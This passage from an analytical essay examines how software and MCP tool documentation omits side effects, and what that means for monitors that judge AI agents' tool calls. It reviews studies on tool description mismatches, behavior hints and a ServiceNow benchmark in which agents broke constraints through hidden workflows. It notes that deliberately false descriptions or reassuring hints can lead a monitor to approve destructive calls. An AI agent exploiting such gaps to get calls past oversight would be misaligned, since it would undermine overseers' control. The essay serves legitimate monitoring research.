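Permissions in Android, Google's phone operating system, come closer to giving a value for m. An app must hold a permission to use a protected part of the phone. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, ranging from changing the wallpaper to sending text messages. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) investigated which methods need which permissions. The official documentation gave requirements for only 78 methods.

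Researchers altered Android to log every permission check, then ran automatically generated tests on its methods. The generator couldn't construct valid inputs for many methods, so they built a second one whose tests a person could edit. They resolved inconsistent results by hand, such as when a method needed a permission only with certain inputs. They found permission requirements for 1,259 methods and six errors in the existing documentation.

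At face value, m is about 0.94, since 78 is 6% of 1,259. But the tests included private and hidden methods, which Google advises outside developers not to use and had little reason to document. For public methods alone, m could be much lower. However, 0.94 is probably too low in another respect, because the tests covered only 85% of the API and probably missed some requirements.

When documentation lists permissions for only some methods, a developer could reasonably conclude that the others need none. That conclusion would have been wrong for more than a thousand of the methods in these tests.

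Developers seem to have guessed when the documentation was incomplete. About a third of the 940 apps that Felt and colleagues examined requested permissions they didn't need, and the researchers traced part of the problem to the documentation. More than half of these apps had one unnecessary permission, and only 6% had more than four. A monitor that treats undocumented effects as possible would make a similar mistake, blocking or escalating calls because of effects they don't have.

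Au, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *PScout*, worked from Android's source code instead, partly because they considered its permission documentation "very incomplete". Their tool traced which calls could lead to a permission check and found more than 17,000 pairs of a call and a permission. This total isn't comparable with the 1,259, which counts methods. The tool also included a pair if any execution of the call might need the permission, whereas Felt and colleagues could record only what happened during their tests. Because static analysis tends to overcount and testing tends to undercount, the true number is likely to be between what the two methods would find.

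Au and colleagues also found that about 22% of the permissions available to ordinary apps would be unnecessary if apps used only documented calls. The calls that require those permissions are missing from the documentation entirely, so a monitor that encountered one would have no description to read.

The more recent *Measuring and Characterizing (Mis)compliance of the Android Permission System* (Barzolevskaia, Branca and Stakhanova, 2024) compared the official documentation for Android 10 to 13 with the source code and found 1,388 contradictions, most of them minor. For example, Android 13 moved a permission for overriding Wi-Fi settings into the public category, but a comment in the code still described it as "not for use by third-party applications". Contradictions like these don't show whether Google has since filled the gap that Felt and colleagues found.

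### Exceptions, usage rules and new versions

Java's exceptions show that a programming language can make an omission informative. An exception signals that something has gone wrong, and it interrupts the program unless the caller handles it. If a method can throw a "checked" exception, the compiler requires the method's signature to declare it. A reader can therefore use the closed reading and assume, almost always safely, that a method throws no checked exceptions if its signature declares none. The compiler doesn't require methods to declare unchecked exceptions, so the reader depends on someone having documented them.

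Monperrus and colleagues found directives about exceptions in 4.1% of the elements they analyzed. The figure doesn't show how many directives are missing, because they didn't count the exceptions that the methods can throw. Even when documentation mentions an exception, a careful reader may not be able to predict whether a method will throw it. For example, one entry in the Java documentation states that implementations "may, but are not required to" throw a certain exception.

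Documentation can also leave out rules about how to call a function. Monperrus and colleagues cite 2003 work in which Karine Arnout and Bertrand Meyer uncovered such rules in the .NET library. An unstated rule is most relevant to a monitor when it determines how much a call affects. In Java's call for looking up access rights to database columns, passing null as the catalog name means that the search isn't limited to any one catalog.

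According to Monperrus and colleagues, a developer who misses a sentence of this sort loses only some functionality, which seems right for a lookup. But if a deletion call followed the same convention and its documentation didn't mention it, a monitor could take the empty field to mean that the call deletes nothing, when it would delete everything.

Documentation also often leaves out changes between versions. Barzolevskaia and colleagues describe the differences between Android versions' permissions as largely undefined or vaguely stated. When the documentation didn't say which version introduced a permission, they had to work it out by comparing the public documentation of neighboring versions.

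In the sample that Maalej and Robillard coded, only 0.7% of members on either platform had text about the environment, a category that includes compatibility problems and differences between versions. However, most members may not have changed in any way worth mentioning, and the coders ignored automatically generated version notes. Separate release notes may also cover some changes, but they would help a monitor only if it received them.

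### From proxies to side effects

Researchers use error codes, permissions, exceptions and usage rules as proxies for side effects, largely because they can be counted. An error code or a permission has a fixed name that a program can search for, whereas a side effect can be a change to anything. Some of these proxies reveal more about undeclared side effects than others.

Error codes reveal the least, because a code indicates that a call failed but not what the call changed before it failed. If `delete_folder` stops after removing 300 of 500 files, it might return the same code as if it had stopped at once. An undocumented error code shows that the call can end in a way the manual doesn't describe, but someone would still have to read the source code to learn what state the call leaves behind. Exceptions have the same limitation.

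Permissions are more informative, since a method that needs permission to send text messages can presumably send one, which may cost money. But some permissions protect only the reading of data, such as the contact list, and an app can delete its own files without permission. A permission also determines which apps may call a method, but it doesn't determine everything the method does once called. In Android, the code that carries out a protected call runs in a system process, which Felt and colleagues describe as unrestricted.

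Documentation that leaves out a permission may also still describe the method's effect. The documentation of a method for sending text messages, for example, would surely mention that it sends them. So a value like 0.94 can't be applied to effects, especially main effects.

The proxies are still evidence against the closed reading as a general rule. Linux and Android have enormous numbers of users, yet their documentation left out facts that a program could extract from the code. Most side effects are harder to find than an error code, so writers probably haven't covered them more thoroughly. Writers may skip error codes because few readers care about them, and take more trouble over an effect that destroys data. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it is plausible for outright destruction but less so for emails, older versions of files or changes to someone else's settings.

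Individual cases are easy to find. JUXT's *The JDK contradicts its own documentation*, an article from a software company, reports fifteen contradictions in the current version of Java's standard development kit, each with a short program that reproduces it. In one of them, a program copies a list and adds a number to the copy, and the number also appears in the original. Java raises no exception or warning, so the program may fail much later, in a different place. The documentation rules out this side effect rather than merely omitting it. Fifteen is only the number of contradictions that JUXT found, not a rate or a count of side effects.

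There appears to be no direct count of undocumented side effects for ordinary libraries, commands or cloud services. For software that runs locally, researchers could make one by adapting the method of the Android study. They could run each call in an isolated copy of a system, record every change to files, settings and network traffic, and have people judge whether the documentation mentions each change. The judging would be slow, and the results would depend on which inputs and starting states the researchers chose. Some changes would also appear only after a delay, which could make them hard to match to the call that caused them. Felt and colleagues had this problem with permission checks, which were sometimes logged under the wrong call when the work happened in the background.

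Cloud services are even harder to check, because outsiders can't add logging to the provider's servers and can observe only the changes that some other call or screen reveals. A company could at least test a sample of the calls its own agents use, but the sample would have to be fairly large to justify assuming that the documentation lists every side effect. If 50 randomly chosen calls showed no undeclared side effects, the true share of calls with such effects could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

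## Tool descriptions written for AI agents

A programmer can read the source code or ask a colleague when a reference page is unclear, but a model choosing among an agent's tools usually has only a few lines of text about each one. The monitor that judges its choice may have nothing more. In 2026, several research groups compared these descriptions with the tools' code. Their counts come closer to measuring undeclared side effects than the counts of error codes and permissions do, because two of the groups treated side effects as a separate category.

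### How an MCP server presents a tool

MCP, which Anthropic introduced at the end of 2024, divides the work between two programs, a server and a host. The server offers the tools and contains their code. The host is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant, and it runs the model and passes the model's calls to the server. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, counted 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official registry of servers.

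The host first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with an entry for each tool. An entry for the storage provider's deletion tool might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "delete_folder",
  "description": "Deletes a folder and its contents.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The host gives this entry to the model along with the user's request. If the model calls the tool, the host forwards the call in a `tools/call` request, and the server runs its code and returns a result.

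Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, also allows an entry to include a display title, icons, an output format and annotations, which are labels for the tool's behavior. An entry has no field for the tool's code. If the server runs on a provider's computers, the host can't read the code. If it runs on the user's machine, a security program could inspect the files, but the host still gives the model only the listing. Using only the listing lets a model work with tools written in any programming language and keeps long programs out of its limited context, but MCP has no way to check that a description matches the code.

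The specification defines the description field as a "human-readable description of functionality", so an author who explains only what `delete_folder` is for complies with the specification. A server may also send a tool list with different descriptions later, so a monitor working from a saved list could judge a call by text that the server has already replaced. Since July 2026, servers have had to indicate how long each list stays fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

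### Seven kinds of inconsistency

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a description-code inconsistency as a mismatch between what a tool description conveys and what the tool's code does. They count the name and input format as part of the description, because the model sees those too. In simplified notation, a tool has an inconsistency if:

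F(stated) ≠ F(actual), or E(actual) ⊈ E(stated)

F is the tool's functionality, the job it does for its caller, and E is the set of its effects on the environment. The symbol ⊈ means that at least one actual effect is not stated.

The condition on functionality is stricter than the one on effects. Functionality has to match exactly, so a description that overstates what the tool does is inconsistent. A description fails the condition on effects only if it leaves an effect out. One that wrongly mentions a 30-day trash folder would therefore satisfy that condition, although it could still fail the one on functionality if the trash folder counts as part of the tool's functionality.

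Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes, which they illustrate with a tool that searches for files.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name." | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the file |
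| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files." | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name." | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name." | Lets every user of the computer change the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name." | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

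The last three subtypes make up the category of undeclared side effects. In all three examples the agent gets the list of files it asked for, so nothing in the result reveals the problem. The disk index wastes time and storage. The changed permissions remain after the search and leave the folder open to tampering. The uploaded query may be sensitive even if no file leaves the computer, for instance if someone searches for "layoffs".

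This category is narrower than the everyday meaning of "side effect". The tool that deletes a file instead of finding it has the worst effect in the table, but Shi and colleagues classify it under functionality because deletion is all the tool does. A monitor that predicted a search would count the deletion as an undeclared side effect too.

Several of Shi and colleagues' examples from real servers have more than one fault. According to its description, a trading tool needs the user's explicit approval for an order, but the code submits the order immediately. A monitor could well approve the call because the description includes a confirmation step that doesn't exist. Another tool is supposed to save generated code to a file, but it also changes the file's permissions so that any user can run it. A third is described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", but the code uploads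 the PDF to an outside service. Shi and colleagues read this description as a promise to do the conversion locally. "Local" could also just describe the file, but on either reading the description doesn't mention the upload.

A tool's description can be wrong by accident, as when an author changes the code but forgets to update the description, or describes a feature that nobody finishes. An author can also misdescribe a tool on purpose, and a monitor that sees only the description can't distinguish the two cases.

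### How many tools are affected

Shi and colleagues started from an existing collection of servers from several online marketplaces and kept the ones written in Python, the most common language, which left 2,214 servers with 19,200 tools. They then used DCIChecker, in which a language model compares each tool's description with its code.

Of the tools, 2,170 (11.3%) couldn't be checked because they had no description. One likely cause is that MCP's Python toolkit can take the description from the docstring, a comment at the top of a function. If the programmer didn't write one, the server lists the tool without a description, and a monitor has to judge the call from the tool's name and inputs. Even a programmer who did write a docstring may have written it for other programmers, without realizing that a model would rely on it.

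The checker flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools with a description as inconsistent, or 11.2%. The paper's headline figure of 9.93% is the share of all 19,200 tools, so it counts tools without a description as if they had passed. Xu and colleagues confirmed a false statement for 11% of functions in ordinary software projects, but the similarity to 11.2% is a coincidence, because several of the seven subtypes are omissions, which Xu and colleagues discarded.

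Mismatched functionality was the main fault in 75.2% of the flagged tools. The most common subtype, at 35.4%, was overclaimed functionality, which often only causes the agent's task to fail. Overclaiming matters more for monitoring when the missing feature is a safeguard, as in the trading tool.

Undeclared side effects were the main fault in the other 24.8%. Shi and colleagues don't express this as a share of described tools, but the calculation is simple:

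0.248 × 1,907 ≈ 473 tools

473 / 17,030 ≈ 2.8%

The checker found an undeclared side effect as the main fault in about one described tool in 36. The share with any undeclared side effect is probably higher, because each tool is counted only under its main fault. Five of the paper's eight real examples combine a functional mismatch with an undeclared side effect, but the authors presumably picked striking cases, so this proportion can't be applied to the rest. The checker also reads only the server's own code. If a tool passes a request to an outside service that then emails everyone in the company, the checker wouldn't count that email.

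Many of the side effects may be trivial, though. Shi and colleagues open with a weather tool that also stores the city in the user's history and reports the query to an analytics service. Another tool returns a document's text but leaves an intermediate file on the disk each time. Neither effect would usually justify blocking a call. The 2.8% is the share of tools with a certain kind of omission, and nobody has sorted those omissions by impact.

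The faults are concentrated in a minority of servers. Although 775 servers (35%) had at least one flagged tool, the 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60% of all flagged tools. Faults within a server also tended to be similar. In servers with more than one flagged tool, two-thirds of those tools had their server's most common fault subtype, perhaps because a single author wrote all the descriptions the same way. One bad description is therefore a good reason to check the others on the same server. An agent's exposure also depends heavily on which servers it uses.

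### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

The checker sometimes makes mistakes, so the 11.2% isn't the true rate. Shi and colleagues examined 400 of its verdicts by hand. Of 200 tools it had flagged as inconsistent, 8 were consistent, and of 200 it had passed, 5 were inconsistent. They used these results to evaluate the checker but didn't apply them to the full dataset. The calculation below, which isn't from their paper, does.

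| Group | Tools | Share inconsistent in the hand check | Estimated inconsistent tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,907 | 192 of 200 | 1,831 |
| Passed | 15,123 | 5 of 200 | 378 |
| All described tools | 17,030 | | 2,209 |

The estimated true rate is 2,209 / 17,030, or about 13%. The checker's estimated recall is 1,831 / 2,209, or about 83%.

Shi and colleagues report a recall of 97%, which is correct for their sample of 400 tools. The sample had equal numbers of flagged and passed tools, but in the full dataset passed tools outnumber flagged ones eight to one. Each of the five missed tools in the sample therefore represents about 76 tools in the dataset, while each flagged tool represents fewer than ten.

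These corrected figures depend on only five missed tools in a sample of 200 that passed. The 95% confidence interval for the share of inconsistent tools among those that passed is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which puts the overall rate between about 11% and 16% and the recall between about 68% and 94%. The reviewers may also have been inclined to agree with the checker's verdicts if they knew them.

The same correction isn't possible for undeclared side effects alone, because the paper doesn't give the subtypes of the missed tools. If undeclared side effects were the main fault in a quarter of them, as in the flagged tools, the 2.8% would rise to about 3.2%. But the checker may be better at finding undeclared side effects than other faults. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues created inconsistent tools for each subtype, and the checker caught 119 of 120 with undeclared side effects but only 26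 of 40 with ambiguous descriptions. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this is only weak evidence that the 2.8% needs a smaller correction.

### Why other studies report different rates

Three other studies each measure something different. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, built a tool called MCPDiff and ran it on 10,240 servers. It uses a language model to list the features in a server's code and those in its README and manifest (a file of basic facts about the project), then measures how well the text covers the code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, used a model to find faults in the tool descriptions of 10,831 servers and sorted them into 18 kinds. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, graded the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers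 for how well they explain aspects of the tool such as its purpose, parameters and limitations.

| Study | Text examined | Compared with code? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Tool descriptions | Yes | 11.2% of described tools flagged |
| Li and colleagues | READMEs and manifests | Yes | 13.6% of servers with a substantial mismatch |
| Wang and colleagues | Tool descriptions | Yes | 773 cases of missing side effects, 931 of undeclared behavior |
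| Hasan and colleagues | Tool descriptions | No | 97.1% of tools with at least one fault |

The 13.6% from Li and colleagues is close to the corrected 13% above, but they counted servers rather than tools and mostly examined READMEs rather than tool descriptions. People read a README when they decide whether to install a server, whereas the model reads the tool descriptions. For example, the README of longport-mcp, a server for a financial trading service, doesn't mention that the server can submit and cancel orders. The server may still describe its order tools accurately in the list it sends to the model, in which case a monitor would have the information it needs.

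MCPDiff also doesn't check for overclaims, which are features that the description promises but the code lacks. These were the most common fault in Shi and colleagues' data. When they built their own version of MCPDiff from the published method, it caught 38 of 40 planted data leaks but only 11 of 40 planted overclaims. It also caught 90 of the 197 real tools that they had confirmed as inconsistent.

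The rate also depends on the cutoff. Li and colleagues count a mismatch as substantial when the description covers less than 80% of the code's features. If every server without a full match counted, the rate would be 48%. Neither cutoff is based on the impact of the missing features. A description could leave out three of a server's 20 features and still be above 80%, even if one of the three deletes data.

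The share of servers with a substantial mismatch was about 11% on one marketplace and 22% on another. Popular servers had fewer of the worst mismatches, but they were also less likely to have a full match, perhaps because larger programs have more features to describe. Popularity is therefore not a good substitute for checking a server's descriptions.

Of these three studies, only Wang and colleagues' lists missing side effects separately. Their 773 cases would be about 7% of the 10,831 servers, but it is unclear whether they counted servers or tools. They call 7,894 repeated tool names about 73% of the corpus, which implies that they counted servers, yet they describe 2,904 cluttered descriptions as tools. If the 773 cases are tools, the percentage should be based on the total number of tools, which they don't give. They labeled the faults with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and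 don't report how often its labels were correct. Their data is from March 2025, only a few months after MCP appeared.

The 97.1% figure from Hasan and colleagues measures how helpful the descriptions are. They found that 56% of descriptions don't state the tool's purpose clearly and that many don't mention its limitations. Clearer text would help a monitor, but they didn't compare the descriptions with the code, so a description could meet all their criteria and still be false.

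Better descriptions do help agents, which gives tool authors some reason to improve them. Wang and colleagues took groups of five servers that did the same job and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group to meet their standard. The model then chose that server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. But a clear explanation of what a tool is for influenced the model's choice about twice as much as complete information about parameters, return values and side effects. An author who wants agents to choose a tool therefore has less to gain from disclosing a side effect, such as sending email, than from explaining the tool's purpose. Fuller descriptions also have drawbacks. When Hasan and colleagues expanded descriptions, agents completed slightly more tasks but took 67% more steps, and in about one case in six they did worse.

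### The four behavior hints

MCP also has a more compact way to describe a tool's effects. Since March 2025, servers have been able to include four yes-or-no labels, called behavior hints, in each tool's annotations. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains what the hints mean and lists their default values.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | False |
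| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It interacts with outside people or systems | True |

The defaults treat a missing hint as a possible risk. If `delete_folder` has no hints, a host should assume that the tool changes data, may destroy it, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. A host that follows these defaults strictly will interrupt users over many harmless calls.

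A hint may also be false. Before MCP adopted the hints, one of its creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked how a host could use a label it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification calls the labels hints, requires hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each host decide how much weight to give them.

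Hosmer's position seems too strict for warnings. If an untrusted server marks a tool as destructive and the host acts on that label, the worst result is an unnecessary confirmation prompt. Acting on a read-only label is riskier, because the host may then skip the prompt before a deletion. So a host can reasonably accept hints that make it more cautious while ignoring those that make it less cautious.

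A trusted server's hints can still be wrong, because an honest company can mislabel a tool or forget to update a label. In Li and colleagues' data, 14 of the 41 servers in the category "Official" had a substantial mismatch between their READMEs and their code. The sample is small and covers READMEs rather than hints, but it is a reason to check even reputable servers.

### How servers and hosts use the hints

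Estimates of how many tools have annotations vary widely. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, or 18%. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry and found that only 26% had no annotations. Organizations that run a public server may take more care than hobbyists who share their code. A tool can also have annotations without any behavior hints, because a display title counts as an annotation. About 40% of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's data had the same pattern of hints, so some developers may be copying a template instead of considering each tool.

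Yao and colleagues define destructive tools as those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. From a sample of 1,000 repositories, they estimate that 70% of these tools neither have a destructive hint nor ask for confirmation (95% confidence interval: 43% to 88%). The missing hints matter because most hosts don't apply the pessimistic defaults. Of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits, 39 behaved the same way whether or not a tool had a destructive hint. Seven of these asked for approval before ordinary tool calls anyway, and the other 32 had no approval step by default.

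The command-line version of OpenAI's Codex was one exception. It asks for approval unless the hints mark a tool as non-destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed system. A tool without hints therefore triggers a request for approval, but a destructive tool whose hints wrongly mark it as safe can run without one.

Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every host asked for approval unless a tool's hints marked it as read-only or non-destructive. They paired each host with each destructive tool in their sample and found that the tool currently runs without approval in 74.9% of the pairs. Under the new rule, this would fall to 5.4%, consisting of pairs whose tools they judged destructive but whose hints mark them as safe. The 5.4% estimate rises to at least 10.6% when they add destructive tools that their automated search missed.

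The improvement would also require someone to answer more questions. Among tools that the search wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which someone has to answer a question would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%. A monitor could answer some of these questions instead of a person, but it would need better evidence than the hints.

Some of the reassuring hints are true by MCP's own definition, which contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. An author could defensibly mark an email tool as non-destructive under that definition, though Yao and colleagues would count it as destructive. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that books a nonrefundable flight for 900 euros, then abandons the trip because the hotel would exceed the budget. The booking was an additive change, but the money can't be recovered. A monitor that takes "non-destructive" to mean "easy to undo" will misjudge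 both tools, even if their authors labeled them in good faith.

The hints are also too coarse for many judgments about impact. Each one applies to a whole tool, so a tool that runs any database command has the same hints whether the command reads one row or deletes a table. Trofimov and Novikov list what a tool must offer to prevent eight kinds of failure, including ways to preview a call, check whether it took effect and undo it. They conclude that the current annotations can't fully express any of these capabilities.

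### Changes since March 2026

The March blog post listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features, such as labels for sensitive data. In April, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group, led by people from GitHub and OpenAI, to review such ideas and make recommendations, which is all it has the power to do. The charter listed four proposals, all still drafts. A new version of the specification followed in July. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a major revision of how hosts and servers communicate, including the removal of the initial handshake, but lists no change to the four hints. The new version also keeps the rule about untrusted servers.

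One of the drafts would add checks before a call, and the charter also includes the question of whether MCP should allow hints that vary between calls. Such hints would let a server mark `delete_folder` as non-destructive for an empty folder and destructive for `/projects/2023`. The server still couldn't warn about the company's mirroring rule unless it had information about that rule.

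## Effects that depend on the installation and its current state

Even when a product's documentation is accurate, a monitor may be unable to predict what a call will do in a particular company's installation. In the storage example, for instance, the mirroring rule turns a folder deletion into the loss of a backup.

An effect is state-dependent if a call has it in some states of the system but not in others. It may depend on a rule the company wrote, a link from one folder to another, a trigger that runs when a record changes, or the data stored at the time. Two installations (customers' copies of the same product, each with its own settings and data) can respond differently to the same call, and so can one installation on different days. For example, deleting a folder on Monday may break no links because nobody has shared its files, while deleting it on Tuesday would break any links created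 since.

Automatic rules can also set each other off. With v as the state before the action and v′ as the state after it, the full change looks like this:

v → v₁ → v₂ → … → v′

The call changes the state from v to v₁. If v₁ meets a rule's condition, that rule changes the state to v₂, which may meet another rule's condition, and so on until no rule changes the state further. The action's effects include all of these changes, but a manual usually describes only the first.

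### Why no general manual could list them

The case against relying on a general manual has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An action's effects depend on the state in which it runs.
2. Each customer creates part of that state, including automatic rules, and keeps changing it.
3. A general manual gives every customer the same text.
4. Therefore, a general manual can't list all the effects that an action will have in each customer's system.

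The effects of nearly every action that changes a shared system depend on that system's current state. The exceptions are mostly calls to tools that only compute a result, such as a unit converter, which a monitor has little reason to flag.

Customers create much of the state in business software, which companies buy partly because they can add their own rules. Providers can more easily document the effects of a fixed set of options. If mirroring were a built-in option, the provider could write, "If mirroring is on, this call also deletes the mirrored copy." That would be true for every customer, and one such sentence per option might cover most of what the options do. But a provider can't describe the effects of a rule it has never seen. It can only warn that a deletion may trigger any rule the customer has set up. This warning gives the monitor a reason to look for rules, but it is the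 same whether a company's rule adds a line to a log or wipes the backup.

When documentation describes an action's effect under a condition, such as "if mirroring is on", a monitor still has to check whether that condition holds.

### Whether local documentation could list them

The argument assumes that everyone gets the same text, but each company could document its own installation. Whoever set up the mirroring rule could add a sentence about it to the tool description that the company's agents see. For a rule that rarely changes, this takes little effort and would probably work. Software could also generate the sentence from the rule, which would keep it up to date.

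Local documentation is more likely to be incomplete when rules interact. The descriptions of two rules can both be correct without either mentioning what happens when one rule triggers the other. A system with 55 rules has 2,970 ordered pairs in which the first rule might trigger the second. Most of those pairs are presumably unrelated, but someone has to find the ones that interact, or the monitor has to work them out.

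Data is harder to document than rules. Suppose a rule applies only to employees who have more than three company devices. A document can state the rule, but whether it applies to a particular employee depends on how many devices that person has at the moment of the call, and text written the day before may be out of date. Text generated at the moment of the call could include the number, but that would be a reading of the current state, which is a form of grounding rather than documentation in the usual sense. The reply therefore works for many rules, but not for the facts that determine whether they apply.

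### A company system with hidden rules

In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle effects of this kind. They used a free developer version of ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests, equipment and staff accounts. The installation held mock data and had more than 4,000 business rules, which typically set one value in response to another, and 55 active workflows, which can carry out many steps across several parts of the system. Agents acted on the system through 108 MCP tools and couldn't see the rules or workflows.

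Two of the workflows involve company assets, such as laptops, and their users' clearance levels. When an assignment leaves a user with more than three assets, the clearance workflow lowers that user's level by one. When a user's level changes, the removal workflow takes away any asset that requires a higher level than the user now has. Under the agent's instructions, nobody may receive an asset above their clearance level.

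Suppose a user has clearance level 3 and three assets, A, B and C, which each require level 2. The agent's task is to assign two more, D and E, which each require level 3. (The levels are illustrative, but the workflows are the ones that Gupta and colleagues describe.)

| Event | User's clearance | User's assets |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | 3 | A, B, C |
| The agent assigns D | 3 | A, B, C, D |
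| The clearance workflow runs | 2 | A, B, C, D |
| The removal workflow runs | 2 | A, B, C |
| The agent assigns E | 2 | A, B, C, E |
| The clearance workflow runs | 1 | A, B, C, E |
| The removal workflow runs | 1 | None |

Both calls return a success message, but assigning E violates the constraint because the user's level has already fallen to 2. The agent has good reason to think both assignments are allowed, since it checked the requirements for D and E against the user's original level. The user loses every asset, including the three the agent did not act on.

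If the user had started with only asset A, the same two calls would have triggered neither workflow, and the user would have ended with A, D and E. To distinguish these cases, a monitor needs the definitions of the two workflows and a list of the user's current assets, in addition to the text of the calls and even a perfect description of the assignment tool.

A more ordinary example is a tool for updating an incident, which in ServiceNow is a reported problem such as a laptop that won't start. The tool's specification consists of the line "Parameters for updating an incident" and 14 input fields, such as the incident's priority and the person assigned to it. Gupta and colleagues show the record of changes from one update, which has 88 entries in four tables. Ten entries modify existing values, and 78 belong to newly created records. Only one of the tables holds incidents, and the other three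 hold measurements and data about response deadlines.

Each of the 88 entries is a single field, and a new record can fill many fields at once, so the count is not a count of harmful side effects. Most entries look like bookkeeping, such as a note that a measurement belongs to the incident table. Deadlines and measurements are standard features of ServiceNow, so its manuals may well describe them in general terms. But a changed deadline could matter to a company that has promised its customers a quick response, and nothing in the tool's specification suggests that an update might change one.

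The record isn't complete either. The researchers removed changes to system tables, which hold background configuration, because some actions produce hundreds of them.

### What agents achieved with and without a record of changes

The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, an agent had to complete a job of about 13 steps without violating any constraint in its instructions. There were ten constraints in all, including a ban on publishing flagged articles and a limit of three active incidents per user. Gupta and colleagues ran each model in two conditions. In one, the agent saw only what the tools returned, which was mostly confirmation that a call had worked. In the other, it also saw the old and new values for every database change outside the system tables after each action.

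| Model | Completed, tool responses only | Completed without a violation, tool responses only | Completed, with record of changes | Completed without a violation, with record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

When agents had only tool responses, between 69% and 91% of the tasks they completed involved a violation, depending on the model. For GPT-5.1, ten of 11 completed tasks did. When agents also had the record of changes, the share fell to between 48% and 62%.

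These percentages come from only 50 tasks. GPT-5.1's sevenfold improvement is an increase from one task to seven, and Opus 4.5's improvement, from four tasks to seven, could easily be chance. The tasks are also five variants each of ten templates, so they are less informative than 50 unrelated tasks would be. Sonnet 4.5's improvement, from two tasks to 15, is much harder to attribute to chance.

The violation rates come from tasks built to lead agents into violations, so they don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. Experts studied the hidden workflows and designed sequences of actions that would break rules, and the researchers turned those sequences into tasks. They also told the agents to follow the described order of steps instead of skipping to the end result. The tasks are good for testing whether an agent notices that an action would lead to a violation, but such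 actions are far more common in them than in an IT department's normal work.

### Why the record helped but didn't suffice

The record arrives only after an action has run, so the agent can use it to judge its next action but not the one that caused the changes. In the asset example, the record would show that the user's clearance had fallen and that D was gone early enough to stop the agent from assigning E, but only after it had assigned D. A monitor has the same problem the first time it sees each kind of action, and if that action is irreversible, it may not get another chance to intervene.

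The record also shows what changed but not the rule that caused the change. An agent that sees a clearance level fall from 3 to 2 has to guess whether the cause was the number of assets, the type of asset or something unrelated. It may need several examples to identify the rule.

Even when the necessary information was in the record, the models often failed to use it. Gupta and colleagues report that agents lost track of users and incidents that had changed several times, and treated a step as done after a workflow had reversed it. The researchers had asked the agents to report tasks that were impossible to complete without a violation, but no model identified these tasks correctly. The two Claude models also occasionally produced output that the software couldn't read, a failure unrelated to prediction.

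Another 50 tasks were closer to a monitor's job. The model received a finished sequence of actions and had to name the constraint it violated and the action responsible. Four models, some older than those in the table, succeeded in 4% to 6% of cases when given tool responses and in 24% to 42% when given the record of changes. On a simpler set, accuracy with the record was 70% to 80%. The models had more trouble when a sequence combined several violations, perhaps because those inputs averaged 109,000 tokens, about twice the length of the others. Every sequence contained a violation, so these tasks don't measure how often a model would wrongly flag a harmless one.

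The record also raised the cost of a task from $0.14 to $0.41 for GPT-5.1 and from $1.79 to $3.60 for Sonnet 4.5. Companies may be reluctant to give an agent access to a log of every change in their database.

### Predicting the changes in advance

A further 67 tasks asked models to predict the record of changes from a sequence of one to five actions. This is the prediction that a monitor would ideally make. The models received the tools' descriptions, the structure of the tables and some worked examples, but not the workflows. Gupta and colleagues scored each prediction by its overlap with the actual record:

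overlap = changes in both / changes in either

A predicted change counted as correct only if the table, the field, the old value and the new value all matched. The average overlap between predicted and actual changes was 18% for GPT-5.1 and 22% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models predicted the entire record correctly in 5% to 9% of cases. They never did so for the first action in a sequence, possibly because they had no information about the starting state. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly erred by predicting too few changes. All three models did fairly well on actions that manage users, where more than half the changes overlapped, but poorly on actions that edit articles or catalog items.

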